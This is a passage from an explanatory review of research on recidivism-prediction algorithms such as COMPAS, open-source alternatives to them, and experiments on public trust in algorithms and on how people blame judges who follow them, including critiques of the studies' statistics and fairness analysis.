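| Ordinary logistic regression | 67.6% |

The last row comes from the appendix, where Waggoner and Macmillen repeated an earlier researcher's analysis. The plain model did at least as well as the three penalised ones, which weakens the case for their choice of method. With thousands of records and only eight variables, there was probably little overfitting for a penalty to prevent. The result still supports their main argument, because it means a court could match COMPAS with a method from an introductory statistics course.

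The new models make about 20 more correct predictions per 1,000 defendants than COMPAS. The comparison favours them, however, because they were trained on Broward County records, whereas COMPAS scored these defendants before anyone knew the outcomes. A fairer test would use data from a county that was not used to develop either. It is therefore safer to call the new models as accurate as COMPAS than more accurate, and equal accuracy is enough for a case that also rests on cost and transparency.

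Waggoner and Macmillen argued that free tools would help poorer courts, that criminologists and statisticians could improve them together, and that defendants could challenge them. They cited a Wisconsin man who claimed that COMPAS's secrecy had violated his right to due process because he could not contest its accuracy. They wanted judges to keep the final decision. They acknowledged that publishing the training data could expose people's criminal records, and proposed anonymising it. This may be difficult, because someone's age, charge and criminal history can be enough to identify them in a small county. They also acknowledged that volunteers might stop maintaining the software, and proposed assigning responsibility for maintenance and raising money for it.

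A more basic objection is that open code does not correct biased data. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that COMPAS may reflect racial bias in the criminal justice system even if the algorithm itself has none. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will acquire longer records, and any model, open or closed, will rate them as riskier. Waggoner and Macmillen accepted that algorithms are only as good as their data, but expected openness to reveal biases and get them corrected quickly.

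Their own analysis doesn't test that expectation. They reported overall accuracy but not whether the models made different mistakes for black and white defendants, the central issue in the COMPAS controversy. They also coded race as a number from 1 (white) to 6 (other), as though the categories formed a scale, so the lasso dropping race from the model means little. Journalists had found disparities in COMPAS by using its scores and the outcomes, without seeing its code. Courts that want outsiders to find bias may therefore achieve more by releasing those records than software.

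### Whether people trust algorithms

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, ran experiments on how much people trust algorithms to forecast political events and reoffending. People trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew little about the algorithm or had read that humans were just as good at the task. The researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. They found that several features that worry scholars mattered little to the public.

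In *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) found that respondents consistently preferred algorithms with more data behind them, although nobody had told them how accurate the algorithms were. This preference could easily mislead them. In research that Waggoner and Macmillen cite, a model with two variables predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did with 137.

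Waggoner and Kennedy (2022), in *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, asked who is most likely to take an algorithm's advice. They recruited 395 people on MTurk and showed them eight real defendants from Broward County. For each one, respondents estimated the chance of another crime within two years, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice came from a judge with ten years' experience, an algorithm or the average answer of 300 other MTurk workers. Waggoner and Kennedy measured its influence as

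weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 40%, receives advice of 60% and moves to 50% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The clearest results concerned need for cognition, the desire to learn and think things through, measured on a scale from 1 to 5. With each additional point, the algorithm's advantage over the crowd grew by 0.09 and the judge's advantage over the crowd grew by 0.05. Both estimates are uncertain enough that they probably don't show a preference for algorithms over judges.

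Waggoner and Kennedy also asked about trust in algorithms in general and related it to four personality traits. Trust was higher among people with a high need for cognition and lower among people who tend to form strong opinions of their own. It was slightly higher among agreeable people and those open to experience. Their table lists 3,022 observations, although each person had only one trust score. If the model treated those observations as independent, the standard errors are too small by a factor of nearly three. With corrected errors, the first two results would probably still be statistically significant, but those for agreeableness and openness probably would not.

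Some legal scholars worry that judges will follow algorithms to avoid blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) presents a scenario in which a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In different versions, the judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows or rejects the advice.

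The first experiment used two national samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9% of the blame scale. Rejecting the algorithm's advice raised blame by about 6%. Neither effect differed reliably from the effect of a probation officer's advice. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Following an algorithm therefore didn't protect the judge from blame, and may have slightly increased it. Many respondents in the second experiment felt that a judge who had followed the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgement.

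That fits *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, a conjoint study in which 1,213 US adults found government algorithms more acceptable when they came with explanations, hearings and human involvement. This result can be reconciled with the earlier finding that the public cares little about several of scholars' concerns, since a person may be happy to take an algorithm's advice on a forecast and still want a hearing when the government uses one to make a decision about them.

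The blame experiments covered only mistaken releases, because nobody can know whether a person who stayed in jail would have committed a crime. They also measured how the public assigns blame, whereas a judge's behaviour depends on how much blame the judge expects. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. The researcher suggested that judges expect some of the blame to fall on the recommendation. If so, judges may be relying on protection from blame that the public would not give them.
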